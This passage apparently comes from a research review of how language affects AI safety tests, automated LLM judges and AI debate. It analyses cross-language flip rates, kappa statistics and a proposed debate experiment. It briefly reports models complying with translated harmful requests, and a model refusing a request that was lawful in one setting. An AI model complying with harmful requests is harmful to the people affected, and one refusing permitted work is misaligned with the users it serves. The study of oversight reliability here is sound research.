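The agents did much worse than the chat models. One passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. The first agent did slightly better in English, but the second did not, and no language was consistently the safest. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so the smaller differences between languages may be due to chance.

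The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. Agents could fail some harmless tasks by using a tool incorrectly, and about 30% of harmless tasks went wrong in English. Translation added more errors. The institutes had to translate about 1,000 tools, written as computer code, and decide which parts of each to leave in English. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could break, and the failure would look like an effect of language.

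Two automated judges graded the agents, and both disagreed with people more often than the grader in the earlier exercise. One disagreed on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, with the highest rates in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. Making an automated judge stricter by the same amount in every language would therefore make its Mandarin grades worse.

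### Testing beyond English

Correcting a translation can change a test's results even when experts rate the translation highly. For *HealMed*, medical experts rated and corrected machine translations of 1,000 questions in each of eight languages. The average ratings were above 4.7 out of 5, yet the corrections changed the models' accuracy on questions with fixed answers by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. These are averages of the absolute changes, because accuracy rose on some sets of questions and fell on others. The experts changed only about 1% of the words in Zulu, so either a few of those words had a large effect or much of the change is noise.

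A faithful translation can also turn a harmful request into a harmless one. One prompt in the ten-language exercise tested whether models would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese graders judged answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so a model that refused to help would have been too cautious. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. But an adapted prompt may have new names, laws and places, and any of those changes may explain a different answer. The four-version design in *ROK-FORTRESS* deals with this problem by changing the setting and the language separately.

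Passing a safety test in English is weak evidence that a model is safe in other languages. If a model complies with none of 200 harmful English requests, its true failure rate on similar English requests is probably below 1.5%. That estimate assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, but translated requests differed enough that Olmo complied with nearly 14% of them. More English prompts would have made the estimate for English more precise without measuring the failure rate in other languages. Testing only in English can also make a model look less safe than it is in other languages, as in the privacy tests, where results were worse in English.

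Debate organizers could test for one-sidedness by asking the model to argue each side of the same questions, in every language they plan to use and with several phrasings, and counting how often it declines. Speakers of each language would have to read a sample of the responses, because automated graders miss polite refusals and arguments that concede too much. The organizers should also check that the judge won't refuse to evaluate the debates. When Lee and colleagues tested models as graders of harmful material, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate but graded only 77.4% of the items and refused the rest.

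AI debates also need a rule for refusals that still occur. If a model loses whenever it declines to argue its assigned side, the result depends on which side it was willing to defend in that language. Canceling the debate, or having another model argue the refused side, would keep the refusal from counting as evidence about the question.

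## Automated judges reading the same answers in different languages

In the government safety tests, the models wrote a new answer to every prompt, so the automated graders judged different answers in each language. Their verdicts therefore depended on the answers as well as the graders. Researchers can test the graders alone by translating one answer into several languages and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, an AI judge might also name a different winner if the same debate were translated.

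### Correct answers in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, which was trained specifically for multilingual use. The judges read answers to reading and math questions, translations, summaries and lines of dialogue, in 25 languages altogether. All were reference answers from existing collections, so a perfect judge would have accepted every one. In one version, the judges called each answer correct or incorrect, and in another they graded it from 1 to 5.

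Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and used Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters, to measure agreement between them. They report an average of about 0.3, but their published results average 0.24 for the yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades. Agreement was lowest for low-resource languages. On the math questions, the kappa between English and Telugu verdicts was as low as 0.002, which is chance level. Neither a larger model nor Aya Expanse's multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

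These kappas are hard to interpret because every answer was correct, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict dominates. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the reading answers, so chance agreement was already 95.4%. Its kappa of 0.14 means that the actual agreement was 96.1%. The same calculation for two other judges shows how little the kappas alone reveal:

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
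|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 98% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3, translations | 54% | 0.15 | 58% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama have almost the same kappa, but Llama changed its verdict between languages about ten times as often. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) saw kappa collapse in the same way on their own set of correct answers and attribute it to the correction for chance rather than to real disagreement. An average kappa near 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that judges contradict themselves on most answers.

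High agreement across languages doesn't show that a judge is reliable here either. A judge that accepted every answer would be perfectly consistent, and a test without wrong answers would not detect this. The test also doesn't show whether a judge that is harsher in Telugu would pick a different winner in a debate.

### Two answers and a known winner

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) came closer to the debate setting with a test called Judge-LS, which uses 419 items from LLMBar. Each item has an instruction and two answers, one of which objectively follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini rewrote every item in Chinese and in a mixture of Chinese and English. Yin told it to preserve all errors, because correcting the worse answer would remove the reason it should lose. Four judges read each pair of answers in all three versions and in both orders, with random word choice turned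 off.

Compared with English, the Chinese and mixed versions flipped between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts, depending on the judge. All four judges were most accurate in English. These are the results for Chinese, with the effect of swapping the two answers for comparison:

| Judge | Correct in English | Correct in Chinese | Flips from translating into Chinese | Flips from swapping the answers in English |
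|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 14.4% | 15.0% |

Swapping the order of two answers, which has nothing to do with their quality, flipped almost as many verdicts as translating them did. Many of the translation flips may therefore come from pairs where the judge's preference is so weak that any change can reverse it.

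The order test can't serve as a wording baseline, though. Some judges favor whichever answer comes first, which can change their verdicts when the answers are swapped but not when they are translated in a fixed order. Subtracting one column from the other would give GPT-4.1 Mini a language effect of −0.6%, which makes no sense. Yin did not paraphrase the items in English or repeat the same prompt, so nobody knows how many flips a harmless change of wording would have caused. Language could account for most of the 10.7–14.4% or only a small part of it.

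The loss of accuracy is better evidence that something about the Chinese versions mattered. With GPT-4.1 Mini, about 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong and only 4% from wrong to right. If the judge were equally unsteady in both languages and nothing else had changed, the two figures should be about the same. The imbalance was statistically significant for every judge (p ≤ 0.011). But Yin's test counts the two orders of each pair as independent evidence, so the weakest result, DeepSeek's, is less certain than it looks.

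This loss could still come from the translation rather than the language. An instruction about English spelling may have no exact Chinese counterpart, and a translator can obscure the flaw that made one answer worse. An automatic check flagged 19 items for problems such as missing text or changed numbers. Without them the flip rates were still 9.1–13.8%, but no bilingual reader checked the rest. All the Chinese texts were translated from English originals. A second set of pairs, written in Chinese and translated into English, would show whether judges are weaker in Chinese or only on translated text.

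### No preference for English

Yin tested whether judges that are more accurate in English also prefer answers written in English. Each comparison paired the better answer to an instruction with its own Chinese translation, so the right verdict was a tie. The four judges usually called a tie, from 82.3% of the time for Claude Haiku to 97.5% for DeepSeek. When they picked a winner, all four chose the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku chose the Chinese version in 15.0% of comparisons and the English version in 2.6%.

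If one debater argued in English and the other in Chinese, these judges would probably not favor the English speaker just for using English. But mixing languages made their verdicts depend more on the order of the answers. Averaged over the four judges, swapping the order flipped 12.1% of verdicts in English, 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in the mixed version. For Gemini, the rate rose from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in the mixed version. The verdict in a bilingual debate may therefore depend more on who speaks first. Checking for this is harder in a debate than with separate answers, because each turn responds to the one before. The organizers might have to hold the debate again with the speaking order reversed.

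### Newer judges on exam questions

Stronger models can be much more consistent. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) compared GPT-6.1, Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a cheap model that gives the probability of each possible verdict instead of writing text. The judges saw 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages, each once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Half of the answers were therefore wrong, so these kappas do not have the problem that affected the earlier study.

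| Judge | Same verdict as in English | Kappa across 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 |

Comparing 0.95 with the older average of 0.24 would exaggerate the progress. On the reading questions, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.14 but gave the same verdict in two languages about 96% of the time, not far below GPT-6.1's 97.8%. GPT-6.1's result is still more impressive, because the newer test is harder to pass by accepting every answer.

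Jev matched its English verdicts less often in some languages than its average suggests. It gave the same verdict as in English 96.8% of the time in Albanian but only 77.5% of the time in Yoruba, though the test's makers class both as low-resource. Across the low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts changed from right in English to wrong, and 1.4% changed from wrong to right. In most of the new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. Qwen tended to make the opposite error, rejecting a right answer that it had accepted in English. On one question in Welsh, Jev accepted a wrong answer and Qwen rejected the right one, although both had judged the same answers correctly in English.

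GPT-6.1 may have been so steady because it could already tell which option was right and so didn't need to rely on how the text was worded. It judged about 96% of the answers correctly. AI debate is meant for questions that the judge can't settle alone, so this test gives little evidence of how steadily GPT-6.1 would weigh unfamiliar arguments.

A judge can also be consistent without judging well. Liu and colleagues had the judges choose between pairs of open-ended responses in 47 language varieties. GPT-6.1 chose the same response 94.6% of the time when the order was swapped, but matched human preferences only 72.0% of the time, counting its ties as half right. The pairs differed between languages, so these results cannot show whether translation would have changed its choices.

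### Whether a clear standard keeps a judge steady

The best evidence that an automated judge can stay reliable after translation comes from a test of AI agents. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translates an English benchmark into ten languages. The tasks take place on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, compares each message or final answer an agent writes with a reference to decide whether it contains what the task required.

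To check the judge, the researchers took 153 records of agents' work that people had already graded in English, translated them and had the judge grade them again. Its agreement with the human grades (kappa) was 0.971 in both English and Chinese, and 0.886 in Turkish, the lowest of the ten languages.

The largest drop, 0.085, corresponds to only a few verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with people on 2 of the 153 records in English and 8 in Turkish. Translation into Turkish therefore changed between 6 and 10 verdicts, or 4–7%, compared with at least 10.7% in Judge-LS. The comparison assumes that a verdict people reached in English is also right for the translation.

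A concrete standard could explain this stability. Checking whether a message gives the correct date leaves less room for doubt than deciding which of two answers is better. On the 97 records from search tasks, in which agents look up particular information, kappa was at least 0.958 in every language, which fits this explanation.

But the two studies also used different judges and tasks, and judges in one assessed a single piece of work while those in the other chose between two. LLMBar also has a fairly objective standard. When Fu and Liu gave GPT-4o detailed rules for each grade instead of a general description, its kappa across languages fell from 0.32 to 0.22 on reading questions and hardly changed on translations. This result doesn't refute the explanation, because detailed rules still leave more to interpretation than a reference answer does. A direct test would give one judge the same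 answers in several languages, with and without a reference answer.

Even with a reference, the judge made mistakes. It rejected two Japanese messages for leaving out a currency unit, then accepted a third with the same omission. It also rejected a Spanish message for misspelling the name "Dupont," which the agent had spelled correctly. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that such errors account for about 10% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results in English and in other languages.

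Most debates have no reference answer, but debaters can narrow a dispute until the judge only has to check one small claim, as in the prime-number example from Irving and colleagues. If concrete standards do make judges more consistent, the outcomes of these debates should depend less on language than when the judge decides on a general impression of who argued better.

### Translated and bilingual criteria

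Yin instructed the judges not to favor any language, but many of their verdicts still flipped. Yin suggests giving judges their criteria in two languages but did not test this. The closest evidence comes from experiments that replaced English instructions with translated ones.

Mehrabi and colleagues tried nine ways of prompting four open-weight judges in 27 languages and collected over a million scores from 1 to 5. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of prompt 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from combinations of judge and prompt, so a prompt can raise one judge's scores and lower another's. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32.

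Neither change is clearly due to language. Gemma's scores were unusually low with the basic English prompt, and other prompts also raised them to the normal range, so translation may have helped only by changing the prompt. Aya's largest drop was 2.16 points in Yoruba, which a poor translation may have caused. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some languages, apparently not Yoruba.

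Higher scores are not necessarily more accurate, so Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the judges' scores with human ratings of translations in African languages. Gemma's correlation with the human ratings was 0.455 with translated instructions and 0.406 with an English prompt that told the judge not to penalize other languages. Aya's was lower with translated instructions (0.219) than with the English prompt (0.326). The two Qwen judges agreed slightly more with the human ratings when their instructions were translated.

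Translation made almost no difference for Jev. Its accuracy went from 89.4% to 89.2% on the exam questions and from 67.4% to 67.0% on the pairs of responses, while the prompts grew by 14–39%. Liu and colleagues recommend English instructions by default. Bilingual criteria might still help where a key word, such as "useful," has several possible translations, because the second language could show which meaning the organizers intended, though this has not been tested.

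Asking a judge to explain its verdict may help a little. In Fu and Liu's experiment, requiring a short explanation raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on reading questions and from 0.11 to 0.13 on translations. Mehrabi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning gave the most uniform scores across languages. But they did not use it to judge translations, where scores varied most by language, and its advantage on summaries alone was tiny.

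### Panels and second opinions

Fu and Liu recommend taking a majority vote among several judges when nobody knows which one is best. Their panel of Llama, Qwen and Aya was more consistent across languages than its least consistent member in nearly every comparison, but it beat its most consistent member in only two of ten. A panel therefore protects against choosing an inconsistent judge, but testing the candidates first and using the most consistent one would usually work better.

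A vote can cancel errors only if the judges make different ones. Jev and Qwen erred in opposite directions in the low-resource languages, so combining their votes in a panel should help. But if all the judges understood Yoruba poorly, they might agree on the wrong winner.

Organizers can also use a cheap judge for most verdicts and send the doubtful ones to a better judge. When Liu and colleagues sent roughly the least confident 10% of Jev's verdicts on the exam questions to GPT-6.1, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 92.7%. Sending the same number at random raised it to only 90.2%. But on pairs of open-ended responses, sending verdicts to GPT-6.1 brought no improvement.

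An AI debate verdict that changes with the language of the transcript would be a good candidate for review. At the flip rates in Judge-LS, about one debate in eight would need review. Comparing verdicts across languages would miss debates in which the judge makes the same mistake in both.

### Judging everything in English

The organizers could instead translate every debate into English and judge only that version. Each debate would then have one official transcript and one verdict, whatever language its audience speaks. Judges in Judge-LS were more accurate in English, which seems to support this, but they read text originally written in English. The judge of a debate held in Chinese would read a translation, including any errors the translator introduced.

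Mehrabi and colleagues tested something similar by telling judges to translate each text into English mentally before scoring it. On the translations in African languages, all four judges agreed less with human ratings than when they judged the original text under English instructions. For Gemma, the correlation fell from 0.406 to 0.331. But the judges were rating fluency, among other things, and translating an awkward Swahili sentence into good English hides its awkwardness. The judges also did their own translating, and a separate, stronger translator might do much better, especially with arguments whose content matters more than their style.

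Small translation errors can still change the outcome. One task in the agent test asked for the cities that the user had "booked a cab to" that month. The Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian versions left out the word "to," so the agents also included a city where a cab had only picked the user up. Caciolai and colleagues attribute about a third of Claude Opus 4.7's language gap to faulty translations of this kind. In a debate, each side could check the English version of its own arguments before the judge reads it.

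### Validation in the language of use

Before organizers trust an automated judge in a language, they need to compare its verdicts with those of people who speak that language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 papers that used automated judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. In 23 papers, researchers compared the judge with human verdicts or known answers in at least one language. In two others they checked only whether the judge was consistent, and in the remaining eight they did not check it at all.

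The main problem is that researchers tend to skip validation in the languages where automated judges are least reliable and where it is hardest to find people to check them. Researchers built one judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without any check used automated judges on text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Fifteen of the papers also relied on a single family of models, and only one combined the verdicts of several judges.

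Doğruöz and colleagues recommend having people grade at least a small sample in each language and reporting the statistical uncertainty. But small samples can detect only large problems. If a judge agrees with Yoruba speakers on 80 of 100 debates, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. A drop of three to six points, like the one in Judge-LS, would be too small to detect in a sample of that size.

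## The same debate held in six languages

Researchers who translate a finished text test only how language affects the judge. Debaters writing in Chinese may also raise different points than they would in English. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, had the same AI models hold the same debates in the six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

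Lai took 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship. Each debate had eight short turns, alternating between the two sides: two openings, two rebuttals, two turns modeled on cross-examination and two closings. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each took two turns. For each motion, the models kept the same turns in every language, so a difference between the Chinese and English versions can't come from a stronger model having opened one of them. Only the motion and the speeches changed language, while the models' instructions stayed in English.

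Google Translate produced the 355 translated motions. Automated checks flagged 43 of them, and 36 were still flagged after corrections, mostly for nuances. Leaving out every motion with a flagged translation hardly changed the results.

### Measuring a return to an earlier argument

Lai wanted to know whether later speakers add new arguments or reword earlier ones. A language model split each turn into one to four claims. An embedding model then compared the meaning of each claim with that of every claim from earlier turns, giving a similarity close to 1 when two claims meant nearly the same thing.

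Suppose that the motion is about subscription services and that a speaker makes two new claims after three earlier ones (the numbers are invented):

| | "Subscribers own nothing" | "Subscriptions spread the cost" | "Firms can raise prices at will" | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Customers only rent what they paid for" | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| "Monthly fees help firms plan" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

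Only the closest earlier claim counts, so the new claims score 0.80 and 0.60, and the turn scores their average, 0.70. One of the Chinese debates contained a real pair of claims on the same subject. The first speaker claimed that subscriptions weaken consumers' property rights and choice. Six turns later, a different model claimed that subscriptions replace ownership with endless renting, so customers lose all control over content they have paid for. The similarity was 0.778, and both human raters called the second claim a repetition.

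The score doesn't show why a speaker returned to a point. A rebuttal often uses much the same words as the claim it attacks, so it can score as high as a restatement.

### Higher scores in Chinese

Lai used three embedding models, because each might treat some languages differently. These are the differences from English:

| Embedding model | Arabic | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
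| BGE-M3 | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.018 | −0.010 | +0.047 |
| multilingual-E5-large | +0.039 | +0.026 | +0.027 | +0.021 | +0.053 |
| LaBSE | +0.029 | +0.058 | +0.065 | +0.083 | +0.047 |

Chinese was the only language to score higher than English on all three embedding models. The other four languages scored lower than English on one model and higher on the other two, so their results reflect the embedding models more than the debates.

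The Chinese gap appeared with every debater and in every repeated run. Measured with BGE-M3, Lai's main embedding model, it ranged from 0.034 for GPT-5.5 to 0.061 for Mistral. When Lai held ten of the debates three times each, the average gaps for the three runs were 0.060, 0.043 and 0.054. Results for single motions were much less stable. The motion with the largest gap in the first run (0.102) had gaps of 0.020 and 0.024 in the repeats.

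This consistent gap could still come from the embedding model, if it scores any two Chinese claims as more similar than the same claims in English. To check, Lai first measured how similar claims were to claims from debates on other motions in the same language, and subtracted that background similarity. The Chinese gap fell to 0.015 on BGE-M3 and 0.034 on LaBSE, and reversed to −0.008 on multilingual-E5-large. A second correction, which also accounted for how widely the background scores vary, left all three gaps positive.

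As a second check, Lai translated the Chinese debates on 30 of the motions into English and scored them again. On BGE-M3, the gap shrank from 0.047 to 0.009. Translation adds noise, which can make similar claims look less alike, so Lai also translated the English debates into Chinese and back. The translated Chinese debates scored 0.014 higher than these. Most of the original gap therefore comes from the Chinese text or from how embedding models represent it, and perhaps 30% reflects what the debaters argued. On the other two embedding models, the remaining gap was 0.003 and 0.015.

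### What people found in the same arguments

Human ratings give less support for a difference in content. Raters read 200 new claims, each paired with its closest predecessor, and judged how much the new claim repeated the earlier one. Their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.195 with the BGE-M3 scores. The scores are therefore a poor guide to whether any particular claim is repetitive, although an average over thousands of claims could still be informative.

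The raters found no clear difference between Chinese and English in how often claims were outright repetitions. After weighting the sample to represent all the debates, the rates were 17.4% in Chinese and 21.1% in English, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Lai nevertheless estimates that outright repetition is 5.3 points more common in Chinese. The estimate pools both languages to find how often people saw repetition at each level of similarity, then applies those rates to the full set of scores. Chinese has more high similarity scores, so its estimated repetition rate is higher. This works only if a given score corresponds to the same rate of repetition in both languages.

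Another of Lai's results suggests that it doesn't. An AI model sorted 200 pairs from the top tenth of similarity scores by what the later claim was doing:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant restatement | 40% | 17% |
| Rebuttal or response | 28% | 42% |
| Refinement or extension | 32% | 41% |

About 6.3% of all English claims and 13.7% of Chinese ones reached the top tenth. Multiplying these shares by the first row of the table suggests that redundant restatements made up about 2.5% of all English claims and 2.3% of Chinese ones, which are nearly equal shares. The extra high-scoring claims in Chinese were almost all rebuttals and refinements. These estimates are rough because there were only 100 pairs per language and Lai checked just 20 of the labels by hand. Still, the results support "Chinese debates return to the same points more often" better than "Chinese debates are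 more repetitive."

Returning to the same point isn't necessarily bad in AI debate either. In the prime-number example from Irving and colleagues, Bob wins by repeatedly returning to Alice's false total, each time in a narrower range. If every turn opened a new subject, the debate would score low on Lai's measure and the judge would have nothing small enough to check.

### Asking for new arguments

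Lai then repeated all the debates with an added instruction to introduce at least one new argument, example, mechanism, affected group or tradeoff in each turn. Similarity fell in every language on every embedding model. On BGE-M3, similarity fell by 0.022 in English and 0.020 in Chinese, so the gap between them barely changed, from 0.047 to 0.049. On LaBSE, the gap narrowed from 0.047 to 0.037, which could be chance. The gap remained under four further versions of the instructions, including a plain paraphrase, though Lai tried these on only ten motions.

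To test whether similarity is related to quality, Lai had Gemini 3.5 Flash grade the English and Chinese debates from 1 to 10 without being told which models had spoken. Debates with higher similarity got somewhat lower grades. An increase of 0.01 in similarity was associated with a grade 0.16 points lower for how well the arguments developed and 0.10 points lower for the quality of the final arguments. The analysis pooled debates held with and without the request for new arguments. That request lowered similarity and raised the grades for development, so it probably accounts for part of the link. If the relationship also held between languages, the 0.014 difference in similarity that remained after translation would lower a Chinese debate's grade for development by about 0.2 points.

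The request also helped English debates more:

| Change after asking for new arguments | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Development of the arguments | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Engagement with the other side | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| Quality of the final arguments | +0.76 | +0.27 |

An organizer who tested this instruction only in English would overestimate its effect in Chinese. But all the grades come from one AI judge, which may use the scale differently in each language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found large, systematic differences between languages in the scores AI evaluators give to single answers (*Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*). Comparing before-and-after grades within one language avoids some of this problem, but ranking Chinese debates against English ones does not.

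The study measures how debates unfold. Nobody picked a winner, and most of the motions have no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether the language changes who wins or whether the correct side wins more often in some languages than in others.

### Two earlier studies of outcomes

Demidova, Atwany and colleagues (2024), in *John vs. Ahmed*, did record winners. They asked GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now long out of date, to write a fictional debate between two people, such as an Israeli and a Palestinian, and required that one side win. They ran each prompt 20 times in English, Russian and Arabic. The Israeli speaker won this often:

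| Language of the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 70% |
| Russian | 60% | 40% |
| Arabic | 40% | 25% |

With 20 runs per language, a difference as large as GPT-3.5's between English and Arabic would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But this was one of many pairings, and others show different patterns. Demidova and colleagues conclude that the models tend to favor the side that speaks the language of the prompt. But in their results table, the Ukrainian speaker beat the Russian speaker at least 70% of the time in every language, including Russian. They also write that the Russian speaker won every English debate with GPT-3.5, which contradicts the table. In debates between a Christian and a Muslim, the Muslim's share of wins rose from 15% in English to 45% in Arabic with GPT-3.5, but fell from 25% to 20% with Gemini.

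A single model wrote both sides and announced the winner, so these were not debates in the sense of Irving and colleagues. The model could have chosen the winner before it started writing. The prompts also differed in more than language, since the English one asked for a "fictional" debate, while the Arabic one left out that word and added that the model must say who won. Demidova and colleagues did not test different wordings within a language, so nobody knows how much these details mattered. Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata later used 8,400 debate prompts in seven languages for *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, but they studied the stereotypes in the speeches rather than who won.

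Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025), in *Bias in the Mirror*, came closer to a judged debate. Two copies of a model argued for and against a statement over four turns. A third copy, with no assigned side, rated its agreement with the statement from −10 to 10 before and after reading them. Most of the statements came from the Political Compass. The researchers ran GPT-4 and Mistral Large in English, Arabic and Chinese, and also measured how far the ratings moved when they merely paraphrased the statement:

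| Average change in rating | English | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, after the debate | 2.49 | 1.50 | 1.69 |
| GPT-4, after a paraphrase | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.50 |
| Mistral Large, after the debate | 1.85 | 2.45 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large, after a paraphrase | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

In English, a debate changed GPT-4's positions more than twice as much as a paraphrase did, but in Chinese it changed them hardly any more than a paraphrase, so a Chinese debate may have had little influence of its own. The pattern across languages also differed between GPT-4 and Mistral Large. Rennard and colleagues suggest that models change their positions more easily in Chinese and less easily in Arabic, but Mistral Large changed its positions far more in Arabic.

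The numbers also call for some caution because the paper prints the same figures for these two models under "all topics" and under politics alone. The statement, the speeches and the judge all changed language together, so the experiment can't show which change made the difference. It measures how far the judge moved but not whether it moved toward the right answer.

### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that holds the same debates in several languages and compares the judge's verdicts. The closest result on questions with known answers comes from a multi-agent discussion without a judge. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, report that a group of agents answered 75.0% of exam questions correctly when they all used English and 67.5% when each used a different language.

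The missing experiment would not be especially difficult, because Lai's procedure already keeps the models, turns and topics the same across languages. Researchers would need to add a judge and questions with right answers.

Crime stories would be suitable because the story settles who did it, and the answer doesn't depend on the reader's country. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used debates over whether a specific person was responsible for a crime, with six AI models as judges. The judges had to decide "which side is more likely arguing the true answer," which is a better question than who argued more skillfully. Each question should appear twice, with the debaters swapping sides, so that a model's fluency in one language doesn't always favor the true answer.

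The judge should also answer before it reads the debate, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Otherwise a judge that already knew the answer in English but not in Swahili would make debate seem to work better in English. As a second safeguard, the judge should assess some answers in each language without any debate. Elasky and colleagues used this comparison and another in which a single adviser argues for an answer.

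All six of Lai's languages have plenty of training text. This helps rule out a poor command of the language as an explanation for the results, but it leaves untested the cases where language is most likely to matter. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about their experiments, reports that debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The same judge could be above that level in English and below it in Swahili. A good first experiment would therefore use English, Chinese and one low-resource language.

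### Separating the debaters from the judge

If an English debate and a Chinese debate on the same question end differently, either the debaters argued differently or the judge assessed the arguments differently. To separate these causes, the experimenters would vary the language of the debate and the language of the judge independently. The judge would read some debates in the original and others in translation, with instructions in the language of the transcript it reads. Because the language a model reasons in can change its verdicts, the judge should also reason in that language, and the experimenters should check that it does.

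Each comparison then needs its own wording baseline:

| Question | Comparison | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Do debaters argue differently in Chinese? | An English debate and a Chinese one translated into English, both read in English | Two English debates, the second on a reworded question |
| Does the judge read differently in Chinese? | One English debate, read in English and in Chinese translation | The same English debate, read in the original and in an English paraphrase |

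The first baseline requires a new English debate, because models' arguments change each time they debate. Lai's repeats of single motions varied widely, which shows how much two debates in the same language can differ. If the experimenters only paraphrased the transcript, they would underestimate this variation and wrongly attribute the rest to the use of Chinese.

In the first comparison, only the Chinese debate has been translated. The English debates should therefore be translated into Chinese and back, as Lai's were, so that translation damages both sides about equally. Readers who know both languages should check the translated questions and a sample of the transcripts, especially words like "not," "only" and "at least" that can decide a case. Half of the stories should start out in Chinese, so that English isn't always the original.

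Because the answers are known, the experimenters can also see whether each changed verdict went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If most of the verdicts that changed in Chinese became wrong, debate would be a worse method of supervision in that language.

### How many questions it would take

Yin found that translation flipped 10.7–14.4% of verdicts on pairs of answers. Suppose that holding a debate in Chinese flips 14% of verdicts and that rewording it in English flips 10%. The experiment needs enough questions to tell these rates apart. For two arms that use different questions, the usual approximation is:

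questions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two flip rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Filling in the numbers gives 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.0900) ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,030 questions in each arm.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline:

| Flip rate from rewording | Flip rate from changing the language | Questions per arm |
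|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | about 160 |
| 10% | 14% | about 1,030 |
| 12% | 14% | about 4,400 |
| 20% | 24% | about 1,680 |

A small pilot should therefore measure the baseline first. With 71 questions per arm, matching Lai's number of motions, the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if changing the language flipped at least about 28% of verdicts, against a baseline of 10%.

Detecting a flip requires comparing two debates, so two arms of 1,030 questions would need about 4,120 debates. Lai's whole study had 1,172. Using the same questions in both arms would take fewer debates, because questions that flip in both would cancel out. If 5% of questions flipped in both arms, about 680 questions would be enough. Each would need three debates, one in English, one in reworded English and one in Chinese, for a total of about 2,040.

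Ten debates on each of 100 questions would provide much less information than one debate on each of 1,000 questions, because verdicts on the same question tend to agree.

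## Agents that bargain, confer or work in different languages

Unlike debaters, who try to persuade a judge, agents that bargain or confer have to persuade each other, so an effect of language on one agent can spread to the rest. The exchange might amplify the effect, or the agents might correct one another until it averages out.

Even a simple majority vote can enlarge or shrink the effect of changing the language. Suppose that switching from English to Chinese raises each agent's chance of finding someone innocent from 50% to 55%. If three agents vote independently, the majority finds the person innocent 57.5% of the time, so a 5-point shift becomes 7.5 points. Random changes tend to cancel, because when one agent changes its verdict by chance, the two that did not usually outvote it. If the agents talk before they vote, their answers are no longer independent, and only an experiment can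 show whether the effect grows or shrinks.

### Three bargaining games

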